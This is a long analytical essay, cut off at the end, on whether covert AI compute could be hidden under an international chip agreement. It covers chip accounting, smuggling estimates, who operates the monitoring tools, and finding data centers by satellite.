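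Another criticism is that even the hidden share is too much compute. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, which one reader took as the computing power of a human brain. On that assumption, the median stock could run at least 1.5 million brain-sized minds, or fewer at many times human speed. A project that knew how to build such minds would need far less compute than a large company has. The AI Futures Project's model largely rules this out by assuming that progress requires a great many experiments and chips. If a small team could find a far more efficient method mostly by thinking, progress would no longer depend on the number of chips, and the argument for a delay of a decade would fail.

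Larsen writes that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the scenario, that they remain very uncertain, and that further work could improve the analysis a good deal. Most of the uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Larsen also lists two open problems that could invalidate the estimate. A covert project might steal a finished model from a legal company, or train its own model on a legal model's answers (distillation). Either would let it skip much of the research that its shortage of chips slows down.

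### If the diverting state runs the controls

The estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% is for China diverting chips while the United States looks for them with access to American companies' sales records. To get a million chips, China would have to get them past those records or take them from its own factories, which don't make many. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. If the world's stock doubles to 200 million H100-equivalents during 2028, the year's production is 100 million. At 1% of Nvidia's output, Huawei would make at most a million that year, which is less than the median estimate.

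A state that controls the main supply chain could get the same 1.5 million H100-equivalents by leaving 1.5% of one year's production out of the records. The AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't measure how hard that would be, because it assumes American investigators who are trying to keep honest records. The lower end of its interval is the most doubtful for such a state, because it describes a diversion that mostly fails, and a state that controls the supply chain has far fewer ways to fail.

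How much compute a state could hide also depends on how many chips it has. Astral Codex Ten says that the plan would let China be as confident about American chips as the United States is about Chinese ones, but the published interval covers only a Chinese effort. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million, or roughly a tenth of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count. If China still had a tenth of the world's chips in 2029, it would have to hide 7.5% of them to reach the median. A country with half the world's chips that hid the same fraction would have 7.5 million H100-equivalents in secret, three-quarters of what the leading company had in the calculation above, and its delay would be a few months instead of a decade.

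A state that controls the chip supply could also keep diverting chips after the deal starts. The Chinese project depends on chips it collected beforehand, which wear out while the legal stock grows. If the controlling state diverted 0.75% of each year's production, it could replace broken chips and expand its hidden stock as fast as the legal stock grows. If the world's stock doubled three times, to 1.6 billion H100-equivalents, the controlling state would have about 12 million and the Chinese project at most 1.5 million.

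The state might also have better methods than outsiders. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and more knowledge than outsiders. The participant was replying to a proposal to keep AI research secret from the public while letting officials from each country sit in the other's labs. Under that proposal, both governments would know about any very efficient new algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other. Plan A makes research public, which removes most of that advantage but also helps every other covert project in the world.

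Joint control limits some of this. Under Plan A, American and Chinese auditors would both be present in the chip factories, so the United States could not simply alter the production figures. It would have to deceive the Chinese auditors or remove chips from American data centers after delivery. If one state had sole control, there would be no foreign auditors in the factories, and other governments would have to rely on their satellites and spies.

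A state with sole control of the chip supply would also decide how much compute everyone else could have. The AI Futures Project's argument depends on legal companies continuing to grow, so that hidden chips become an ever smaller share of the total. A state that wanted a lead could approve new data centers slowly, or ban advanced research on safety grounds, and a few hundred thousand hidden chips would then make up most of the world's research compute.

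## The view that whoever controls the supply also controls the evidence

A controller that kept chips for itself would also hold most of the records that could expose it. This is the basis of a more pessimistic view of detection, and the argument has four steps:

1. The strongest tools for finding forbidden training are chip registers, factory inspections, checks on where chips are, and monitoring inside data centers.
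2. The controller operates these tools.
3. Their results therefore reveal little about the controller, which would report that all was well whether or not it was cheating.
4. Outsiders have to rely on other tools, which are weaker, especially against small sites.

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on who does the looking. Suppose another government thinks there is a 10% chance that the controller is training in secret. Independent inspectors who would catch a cheater nine times out of ten then search and find nothing. The chance falls to about 1%:

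(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

If the controller's own inspectors report the same thing, and would have reported it whether or not the controller was cheating, the chance of cheating stays at 10%, even after ten years of such reports. If outsiders whose own tools would catch a cheater three times out of ten found nothing, the chance would fall only to about 7%.

The argument works if one body operates all the strong tools and nobody else has a copy of the results. Whether those conditions hold depends on who controls the supply.

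### Who can use which tool

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of detecting unauthorized training and data centers by what they require. Five can work without the suspected state's consent: remote sensing (mainly satellite images), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need access to the sites. The other two, location tracking and chip-based reporting, need rules about how companies build chips. In chip-based reporting, the chip or the network card beside it sends a signal when someone uses the chip for forbidden work.

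The paper deals with one state that suspects another, and its classes apply less well when the cheating state controls the chip supply. Customs data, for example, would show a surge in imported AI chips beyond what a country's declared sites need, but a state that makes its own chips doesn't import them. Banks report suspicious purchases to their own government, which in this case is the suspect. Monitoring energy use without consent means obtaining the grid's data by espionage. Of the five tools that need no consent, only satellites and whistleblowers remain largely outside that state's control.

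The table applies the ten methods to three kinds of controller. Outsiders watch the single state, the two joint controllers watch each other, and the agency watches one of its powerful members. The entries are inferences from who would operate each method, and they don't account for how small a site each method can find.

| Method | Requires | Against a single controlling state | Between two joint controllers | By an agency, against a powerful member |
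|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | no consent | works | works | works if other members share images |
| Whistleblowers | no consent | works if they can reach another country | works if they can reach the other side | works if the member cannot read the reports |
| Energy monitoring | no consent, if by espionage | espionage only | espionage or agreed meters | agreed meters |
| Customs data | no consent | only for parts made abroad | only for parts made abroad | works if exporting countries report |
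| Financial intelligence | no consent | only for payments abroad | only for payments abroad | only for payments abroad |
| Data center inspections | access | fails | works where the host consents | works outside exempt sites |
| Chip factory inspections | access | only at factories abroad | works if both send inspectors | works |
| AI developer inspections | access | fails | works where the host consents | works where the host consents |
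| Location tracking and chip-based reporting | hardware rules | fails | works if both can check the design | works if the member does not control the design |

Joint control restores the inspections because each government has its own inspectors. Arms control offers plenty of precedent. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so neither government had to take the other's production records on trust. The equivalent for AI would be a Chinese team at the gate of an American chip warehouse and an American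 team at a Chinese one.

If the two governments decided to cheat together, everyone else would be back in the position of outsiders watching a single state.

Bilateral treaties have also protected satellites. They contain all ten of the dataset's clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven of its bans on concealment. A state that controlled the chip supply without a treaty would have made neither promise, so it could put a data center underground without breaking any rule. *Article X*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would extend both promises to many states. A ban on concealment is hard to enforce against a state that hides things well, but it would at least make the hiding itself a violation, even if nobody could show what went on inside the site.

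### Searching for hidden sites only once

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems. The controller has to stop monitored data centers from doing forbidden work ("prevent escape"), make sure all new chips go to monitored data centers ("prevent uncontrolled resource acquisition"), and find existing chips that their owners have not declared ("detect hidden capacity").

They argue that if the controller tracks every new chip, it needs to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins. The reasoning is a matter of simple accounting:

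hidden chips now = hidden chips at the start + new chips diverted since − hidden chips that have failed

With complete tracking, nobody diverts new chips, so the hidden stock can only shrink. This is attractive because finding hidden sites is expected to be the first problem to become unmanageable as forbidden training needs less compute. A controller could put all its effort into one search and then guard the factories.

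But the result assumes that whoever tracks the chips is honest. If factories made 100 million H100-equivalents in a year and the controller diverted one in a thousand, it would gain 100,000, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. It could do the same the next year. Other governments could not tell from the controller's register whether any chips had been diverted, so they would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.

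The paper's last resorts, halting chip production if tracking fails and cutting the power to a data center if monitoring fails, have the same weakness. Both depend on the controlling state, which would be unlikely to close a factory to stop its own diversion of chips.

The paper does not specify who would operate the system or how two powers would check each other, so its finding shows only what an honest operator could achieve.

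They also find that the eight existing proposals focus more on preventing escape than on new chips and hidden sites. That emphasis suits an honest controller. Outsiders who distrust the controller can't enter its data centers or follow its chips through the factory, so searching for hidden sites is the only one of the three jobs they can do without its help.

### A supply chain spread over several countries

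The best answer to the pessimistic view is that no government controls the whole chip supply, because the few companies that dominate it are in several countries. ASML, whose lithography machines print the patterns on chips, is Dutch, and TSMC is Taiwanese. Of the three memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that no alternative comes close in scale or in the share of chips that come out usable.

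These companies all keep their own records because they have to send invoices, so outsiders have several ways to check a production figure. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a factory's floor area and number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it can make. A memory company could do a similar calculation. If each AI chip needs six stacks of memory, a million unrecorded chips would need six million stacks, which some company must have sold. To hide the chips, a controller would need several companies to alter their records, or their governments to ignore the discrepancy.

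The United States comes closest to controlling the chip supply alone. Nvidia and Micron are American, and Washington already restricts what foreign companies may sell to China. An American agency would still struggle to get a large number of chips without anyone abroad knowing, since TSMC would have made most of them. But it could take chips that American companies had bought openly. Taiwan's export records would show that the chips went to the United States, but not what happened to them afterward.

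Foreign governments also have to be willing to act on what they know. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense, and might not want to ask why American memory purchases looked too high. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states have historically not called for challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. A violator that was itself a great power would presumably have even less to fear. A divided supply chain therefore protects the chip count fairly well against American cheating, but does much less to reveal where the chips go.

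China's position is almost the reverse. It could not control the world's supply without Taiwan, and even with Taiwan it would need lithography machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea or the United States. It does control a small supply chain of its own, which produces Huawei's chips, and no foreign company has full records of it. But the number of chips China can make is limited. If Huawei buys foreign memory, the sellers know roughly how many chips it can build. Without foreign memory, the forecasts put its output at a tiny share of Nvidia's.

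The division of the supply chain is a much better safeguard against concealment by an international agency. The agency would own no factories, and companies or governments would already have nearly every number in its register. If an official deleted 10,000 chips from the register, TSMC, the buyer or their governments could discover it by comparing their figures with the agency's.

They could make that comparison only if they were allowed to see the register. Under *Article X*, inspectors may pass on to the Executive Council only what is pertinent to the treaty, to protect the inspected state's secrets. The rule is reasonable, and states would probably refuse to sign without something like it, but it also gives the agency's staff a good excuse to withhold a figure.

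Staffing could be another weak point. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical-weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. An agency that couldn't match industry salaries might have to borrow experts from the companies and governments it was supposed to inspect. A powerful member could then fill key jobs with its own people.

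Some proposals would make enforcement easier but weaken the safeguard. Scher and Thiergart recommend that states jointly control exports of chipmaking equipment, partly because fewer countries would then need monitoring. That would help an honest controller, but with fewer countries producing chips, fewer governments would have their own records.

Scher and colleagues accept that a state could use centralized AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training, and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison may be right, but it doesn't address whether anyone would notice the misuse. Of the safeguards they suggest, multilateral control would help most with detection because it would let a second government look for misuse.

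### Monitoring that reports to one side

A tool built into the chip may not avoid the problem, because the chip's designers and manufacturers may be loyal to a government. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could tamper with the controls during production, for instance by adding a backdoor, a hidden way around them. If the state that controls the supply also supervised the factories, it could have every chip report its location and still know how to make a few thousand of them report a false one.

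A smaller version of one-sided monitoring already exists. In a press release on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The stated purpose is to combat smuggling. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company's wider compliance measures particularly affect its partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Cloud companies there must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to another outlet's report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

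An earlier Nvidia post introduced the software as an "opt-in" service to help data center operators keep their chips healthy and running. A program on the customer's machines continuously sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, a separate Nvidia service uses cryptography to check that the hardware and its software are what they should be.

The new requirement gives American auditors a better view of chips in Malaysia without giving Malaysian or Chinese auditors any view of chips in Virginia. If the United States became the controller and extended this arrangement, it could know where most foreign chips are while other countries knew little about American ones.

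It is still a long way from that. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, about one in 200 of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count, and it works only on Nvidia's hardware. The measurements also go to Nvidia first, so its employees might notice something the government would prefer to hide. But those employees may not be very independent of the government. In the same announcement, Nvidia said it had created a national security team of people who have held government positions, led by a new vice president for global intelligence.

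Sending the same measurements to a second government could make the arrangement mutual. That would help only with chips that run the software, and both governments would need to trust the checks. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic about the commercial uses of confidential computing, a set of chip features that can keep data private while proving which program ran on it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used it in a trial where they inspected one another's code and ran it on private data. But Harack doubts that today's versions could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, because nobody designed them for that. Harack's proposed remedy is again a jointly run neutral data center, which requires two sides.

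### Deciding whether a discrepancy is an error

Even with good records and two honest sets of inspectors, somebody has to decide what a mismatch means. Clerks mistype serial numbers, companies return faulty chips, and shipments arrive late. If one entry in a thousand were wrong for such reasons, a register of 20.2 million chips would have about 20,000 discrepancies. The 320 H100s that could break the strictest proposed ban in 90 days would account for less than 2% of them.

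A controller might therefore be able to cheat without forging anything. Its officials would only have to accept a poor explanation for a few hundred missing chips, as they had accepted thousands of similar explanations before. If the case came to light, they could call it an honest mistake, and it would be difficult to prove otherwise.

The same problem comes up inside data centers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector who finds an unexplained job on the chips has to judge what it was for, probably with help from the people who ran it.

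Under *Article X*, the agency's analysts would collect reports from member states and whistleblowers, and the Executive Council would decide whether to ask for more information, propose a challenge inspection or do nothing. An inspection would need a majority of the council. If the United States and China were the only members, either could block an inspection of itself, but on a council of five, three members could overrule the suspect. The suspect would have up to 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials could search vehicles leaving the site, making it hard to remove the chips, but the staff inside could delete files.

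Andersson Sundén and colleagues would take part of this decision away from governments. In their proposal, unusual patterns in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse a great power. They would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with measurements that companies volunteered. A state that controlled the chip supply could distort much of this data unless other governments had their own sources.

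Someone would also have to decide how large a discrepancy must be to trigger a challenge inspection. With a limit of 20 such inspections a year in any one country, inspectors would have to ignore nearly all discrepancies if there were thousands. If the controller chose the cutoff, it could set it just above the size of its own project. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating these triggers as remaining work.

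## Whether chips can be taken without leaving a gap in the records

Nobody can argue over a discrepancy until somebody has added up the figures. Nuclear inspectors have done this for decades. They take the uranium or plutonium at a plant at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the answer with what they find at the end. Chip accounting applies the same sum to AI chips:

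opening stock + production − transfers out − proven destruction = closing stock

For one country or company, chips received from elsewhere count alongside production. For the whole world, transfers cancel out.

Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium, which sticks to pipes and which inspectors can measure only approximately. A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times what the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb. Chips can be counted one by one and usually have serial numbers, so an honest count should be off by no more than a few clerical errors.

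The weak point in the sum is destruction, because the people who hold the chips report how many have failed. Suppose factories make 10 million chips in a year and the holders write off 2% of them, when only 1% truly failed:

10,000,000 × (2% − 1%) = 100,000

The records show no gap, but 100,000 working chips have been taken. If they are as fast as H100s, they would fill a site of about 130 MW.

An outsider would struggle to say whether 2% was too high, because operators rarely publish failure rates. Even careful outside estimates rely on guesses. When Epoch AI estimated how many chips the cloud company CoreWeave owned, it assumed that the company had retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023 and none of its 2023 chips in 2024.

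Outsiders can easily expose false write-offs if they can ask to see the dead chips. In the example, half of the 200,000 write-offs are false. If outsiders picked ten at random, the chance that all ten would be genuine is about one in a thousand (0.5^10). Scher and colleagues' rule that a broken chip counts as working until someone certifies its destruction would allow this test, as long as someone other than the controller does the certifying and nobody shreds the chips before outsiders can inspect them.

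Inspectors can also use random sampling to detect chips that are not where the register lists them. If 1% of the listed chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. Sampling is far less useful against the smallest projects. If only 320 of 20 million chips were missing, inspectors would have to check nearly 190,000 for the same chance.

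### What outsiders can count now

No public register of AI chips exists. The best substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use. It traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to their owners; the number of actual chips is smaller. The remaining 4.5 million are partly accounted for. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of known and unknown owners, including dozens of small cloud companies.

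Epoch AI mostly infers who owns the rest of the chips from who spent the money, rather than by tracing the chips themselves. Nvidia says its few largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Analysts estimate how much of that comes from Microsoft, Amazon and the others, and Epoch AI checks some of the results against those companies' total spending on buildings and equipment.

Estimates of chip ownership are accurate enough to show who the big owners are, but they would miss a diversion of 100,000 chips. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 at 21%, while a model based on Microsoft's own spending gives 18%. Epoch AI reasonably treats the two figures as consistent. But Nvidia's data center revenue that year was around $200 billion, so the gap is about $6 billion, enough to buy at least 120,000 chips at $50,000 each.

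Outsiders can make better estimates for a company that publishes more. CoreWeave discloses its power capacity and has disclosed some chip counts, from which Epoch AI estimated that it was running 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, that estimate implies revenue of $4.93 billion for the year, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. A second check, based on the computing power per megawatt at a different company's data center, gives 734,000 H100-equivalents. The discrepancies are about 3% and 6%, which is very good for work done from outside, but 6% of CoreWeave's chips is 47,000 H100-equivalents, enough to break the strictest proposed ban in about 15 hours.

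Chips that have left the factory but aren't yet running are even harder to track. The ownership figures leave out Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about a month's sales. An Epoch AI essay, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by then but only 16 million were running, assuming chips take one quarter to go into service. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, server factories and unfinished buildings. A controller could list 100,000 stolen chips as awaiting installation and probably not have to explain them for months.

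Honest mistakes can be large too. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it handled Oracle's chips. The error had inflated its estimate of the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is ten times the number of chips missing in the worked example.

Some of the public figures have since improved. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the buildings that hold 15% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the institute covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new database, built from customs records, with estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

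The breakdown by owner covers chips only up to the end of 2025, when five American companies held about 71% of the total. Chipmakers have added to that total quickly since then. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal to a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

### How many chips smugglers have taken

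The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is the closest thing to a real test of chip accounting. American law forbids the trade, sellers keep records, and inspectors visit some of the buyers. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million).

The study estimates the same quantity in two ways. One starts from public allegations that chips were diverted or went missing, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. As a rough illustration, if half of the alleged chips arrived and a quarter of all smuggling came to light, the total would be

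300,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

The full model, which treats each large case separately, gives a median of 530,000.

The other method estimates sales from dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. The researchers used a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 chips. The final estimate averages simulations from both methods and gives more weight to the one based on allegations.

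The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both. The least certain number is the share of smuggling that is discovered. The researchers chose a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and their main text gives a range of 10% to 80%. In the rough calculation above, a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give about 190,000.

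Earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and a later ChinaTalk estimate put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median is 466,000 physical chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares a total of about that size to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

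One of the largest cases came to light through a comparison much like chip accounting. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap was visible because the import figures and site counts came from different sources. It doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

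Searching documents for the chips by name finds very few of them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China, worth $13.4 million. At $34,000 each, that is about 400 chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* adds 56 more chips from university contracts, where they were often hidden inside large orders for other equipment. The total is about one in a thousand of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved. C4ADS considers these counts almost certainly too low.

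Physical inspections have also failed. In August 2025, compliance staff at Super Micro, an American server company, recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports prosecutors' allegation that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. At the usual eight chips per server, about 17,000 chips would have been missing from a site that had just passed an inspection. That December, on the eve of a visit by the US Commerce Department, a camera allegedly recorded a Taiwanese broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say the dummies also fooled the government's auditors (Fortune, 2026). The broker pleaded guilty to four charges in November 2026, while a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty.

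Investigators later pieced much of this together. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of the servers reached China in April and May 2025, and they announced the charges in March 2026, about ten months later. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in about that time. Officials were suspicious earlier, since the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges, but other governments might have learned of the case only when it became public.

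### What a controller could do differently

A state that controls the chip supply wouldn't need to deceive inspectors, because it employs them. It could keep the chips in its own country instead of sending them through Malaysia in unmarked boxes, and it wouldn't need to sell them. Half of Epoch AI's method depends on dealers who have to find customers, and in every known diversion case the chips went through middlemen. A state that moved chips from one of its own warehouses to a secret site would leave no evidence of sales or middlemen, so the 25% detection rate is probably too high for it.

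Taking chips secretly might not require many officials. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Those 74 would hold almost 600 chips, more than enough to break the strictest proposed ban within 90 days.

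A state that controls the chip supply still depends on a supply chain that crosses several borders, so other companies and governments have records it can't rewrite. Which records would help reveal a false entry depends on where in the chain the state makes it.

| False entry | Outside records that could expose it |
|---|---|
| The factory made fewer chips than it really did | Sales of memory, packaging and other parts; payments to the factory |
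| Good chips failed their factory tests | Reject rates at similar factories; the rejected chips |
| Working chips broke down in use | Warranty claims; the dead chips |
| Chips are in transit or storage | Shipping, customs and insurance records |
| Chips are at a site where they are not | A count by outside inspectors; the site's electricity use |

Memory sales are good evidence of unrecorded chip production only when that production is large enough. At six memory stacks a chip, 100,000 unrecorded chips would add 600,000 stacks to the 60 million that the recorded 10 million chips need. But if factories normally ruin 2% of stacks during packaging, they would lose 1.2 million a year, and a controller could hide the extra 600,000 by reporting a loss of 3%. To detect the unrecorded chips, someone would have to check the losses as well as the sales.

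Memory sales wouldn't expose false write-offs, because the factory made those chips openly and bought the right number of parts. Warranty claims might reveal a false write-off. An owner whose expensive chip fails early normally asks the maker for a replacement, and the maker wants the failed chip back. A hundred thousand early failures would therefore look odd if the owners made no claims or returned no chips. This evidence would disappear if the controller waited until the warranties had expired before writing the chips off.

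Hiding the payment for chips is harder than faking their serial numbers. At $34,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, and a chipmaker with outside auditors can't easily leave that much revenue out of its accounts. But the chipmaker's accounts would be accurate if the state took chips that a cloud company had bought openly, because only the cloud company's accounts would have to be false. Epoch AI's ownership data assumes that none of the chips Nvidia sold to its largest customers were diverted to China. Ruling out diversion from these customers seems safe when the concern is smuggling, but much less safe if their own government might be taking the chips.

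Outsiders could also compare a country's supply of chips with its apparent use of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every chip China could have obtained, and a companion article works backward from the compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. If the supply were much larger than the use, some chips might be hidden or idle. The comparison is too rough to find 100,000 chips, but it might show that a country had far more chips than it admitted.

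Like Nvidia's new rule for cloud companies, the proposed Chip Security Act would improve the records of chips abroad but not of those in the United States. Congress was considering the act in November 2026 as part of the annual defense bill. It would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted, such as site inspections or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do it.

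Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections, which owners could prepare for by moving things before the auditors arrive. The passage Rehman quotes also does not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

Signals from the chips would also need better security. Scher and Thiergart explain that a chip can prove its location by replying to servers around the world, which measure how long each reply takes. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make a missing chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart would start with inspectors, who would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires no new technology, but the inspectors would need access.

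### A trial that could settle it

Nobody seems to have published a complete account of even one type of AI chip, from the factory to the data center and the scrap heap. A trial could follow one producer's full output for a year. Google's TPUs would be a fairly easy place to start, because Google has owned nearly all of them, although Broadcom plans to sell some to other companies. Auditors from two countries would separately collect figures for chips entering and leaving packaging, memory makers' sales, payments, deliveries, and dead chips. They would then visit data centers to check a random sample of chips.

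The organizers should also test the auditors by falsifying some records. Before the audit, they could remove a few hundred or a few thousand chips and write them off, list them as in transit or leave them out of the production figures, without telling the auditors which ones. The results would show which false entries the auditors find and how many chips go missing through ordinary mistakes.

At the late-2026 rate of about 800,000 TPUs a quarter, a year's output would be around 3 million. If honest record-keeping left 1% of them unexplained, a controller could take about 30,000 chips a year without the loss standing out, or about 300 if only 0.01% were unexplained.

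## Whether the building, its power and its heat can be seen from outside

A controller that kept 30,000 chips a year off its register would still have to house and power them. If each were as fast as an H100, those 30,000 chips would need 30 to 45 MW. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of for as long as the chips run. Outsiders who don't trust the register can therefore look for the building, and they can do much of that by satellite.

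### What a large site looks like from above

The biggest data centers are hard to miss. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will take up more land than 450 soccer fields and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But warehouses and car factories can be enormous too, so analysts look for equipment those buildings lack.

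Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies modern AI data centers by a combination of three features. Cooling units, which look from above like boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the walls. Power lines lead to a nearby substation, where transformers lower the voltage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a huge building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

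A data center's power and cooling equipment is easier to see at some sites than at others. Substations are usually outdoors in the United States but often indoors in China. Some data centers get their power from a plant miles away. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, though one such building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

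A data center's construction is easier to see from outside than its operation. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Images can also be used to check a developer's claims. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image taken 18 days earlier, which showed that the foundations were unfinished.

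Satellites with thermal sensors can also detect a data center's heat. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, released one of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 meters. Such an image can help show whether a finished data center is running, but probably not what it is computing. The Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and a hall full of AI chips would give off heat in much the same way.

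Outsiders can learn a lot about a data center in a country that does not let them in, as Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site from October 2023, when land clearing began, to August 2026, when it had the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips and 170 MW of power for its computing equipment. The researchers judged that a building was operating when they saw colored smears on its cooling fans. Spinning fans look smeared because the satellite's camera records each color at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 the researchers also saw water vapor above some of the cooling towers. They could tell one of the site's three zones apart from the other two because it lacked the cooling capacity that AI chips need.

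However, the analysts also had public information from China. Work began after an official ceremony, and the local government announced when one building had passed a completion check. The estimate also uses a published figure for how full the racks in the area are. For a secret site, outsiders would have little beyond images.

### How open-source researchers find the sites

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center from a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. In one case, researchers had read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident. A search for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio turned up Amazon and Microsoft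 data centers.

Permits supply much of the detail. An American data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air. The application may include the number of generators, the power of each, the address and even blueprints. The generators' total capacity is often a good guide to the site's peak power, although the largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup capacity than their full load requires.

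Where there is no permit, the researchers estimate power from the cooling equipment:

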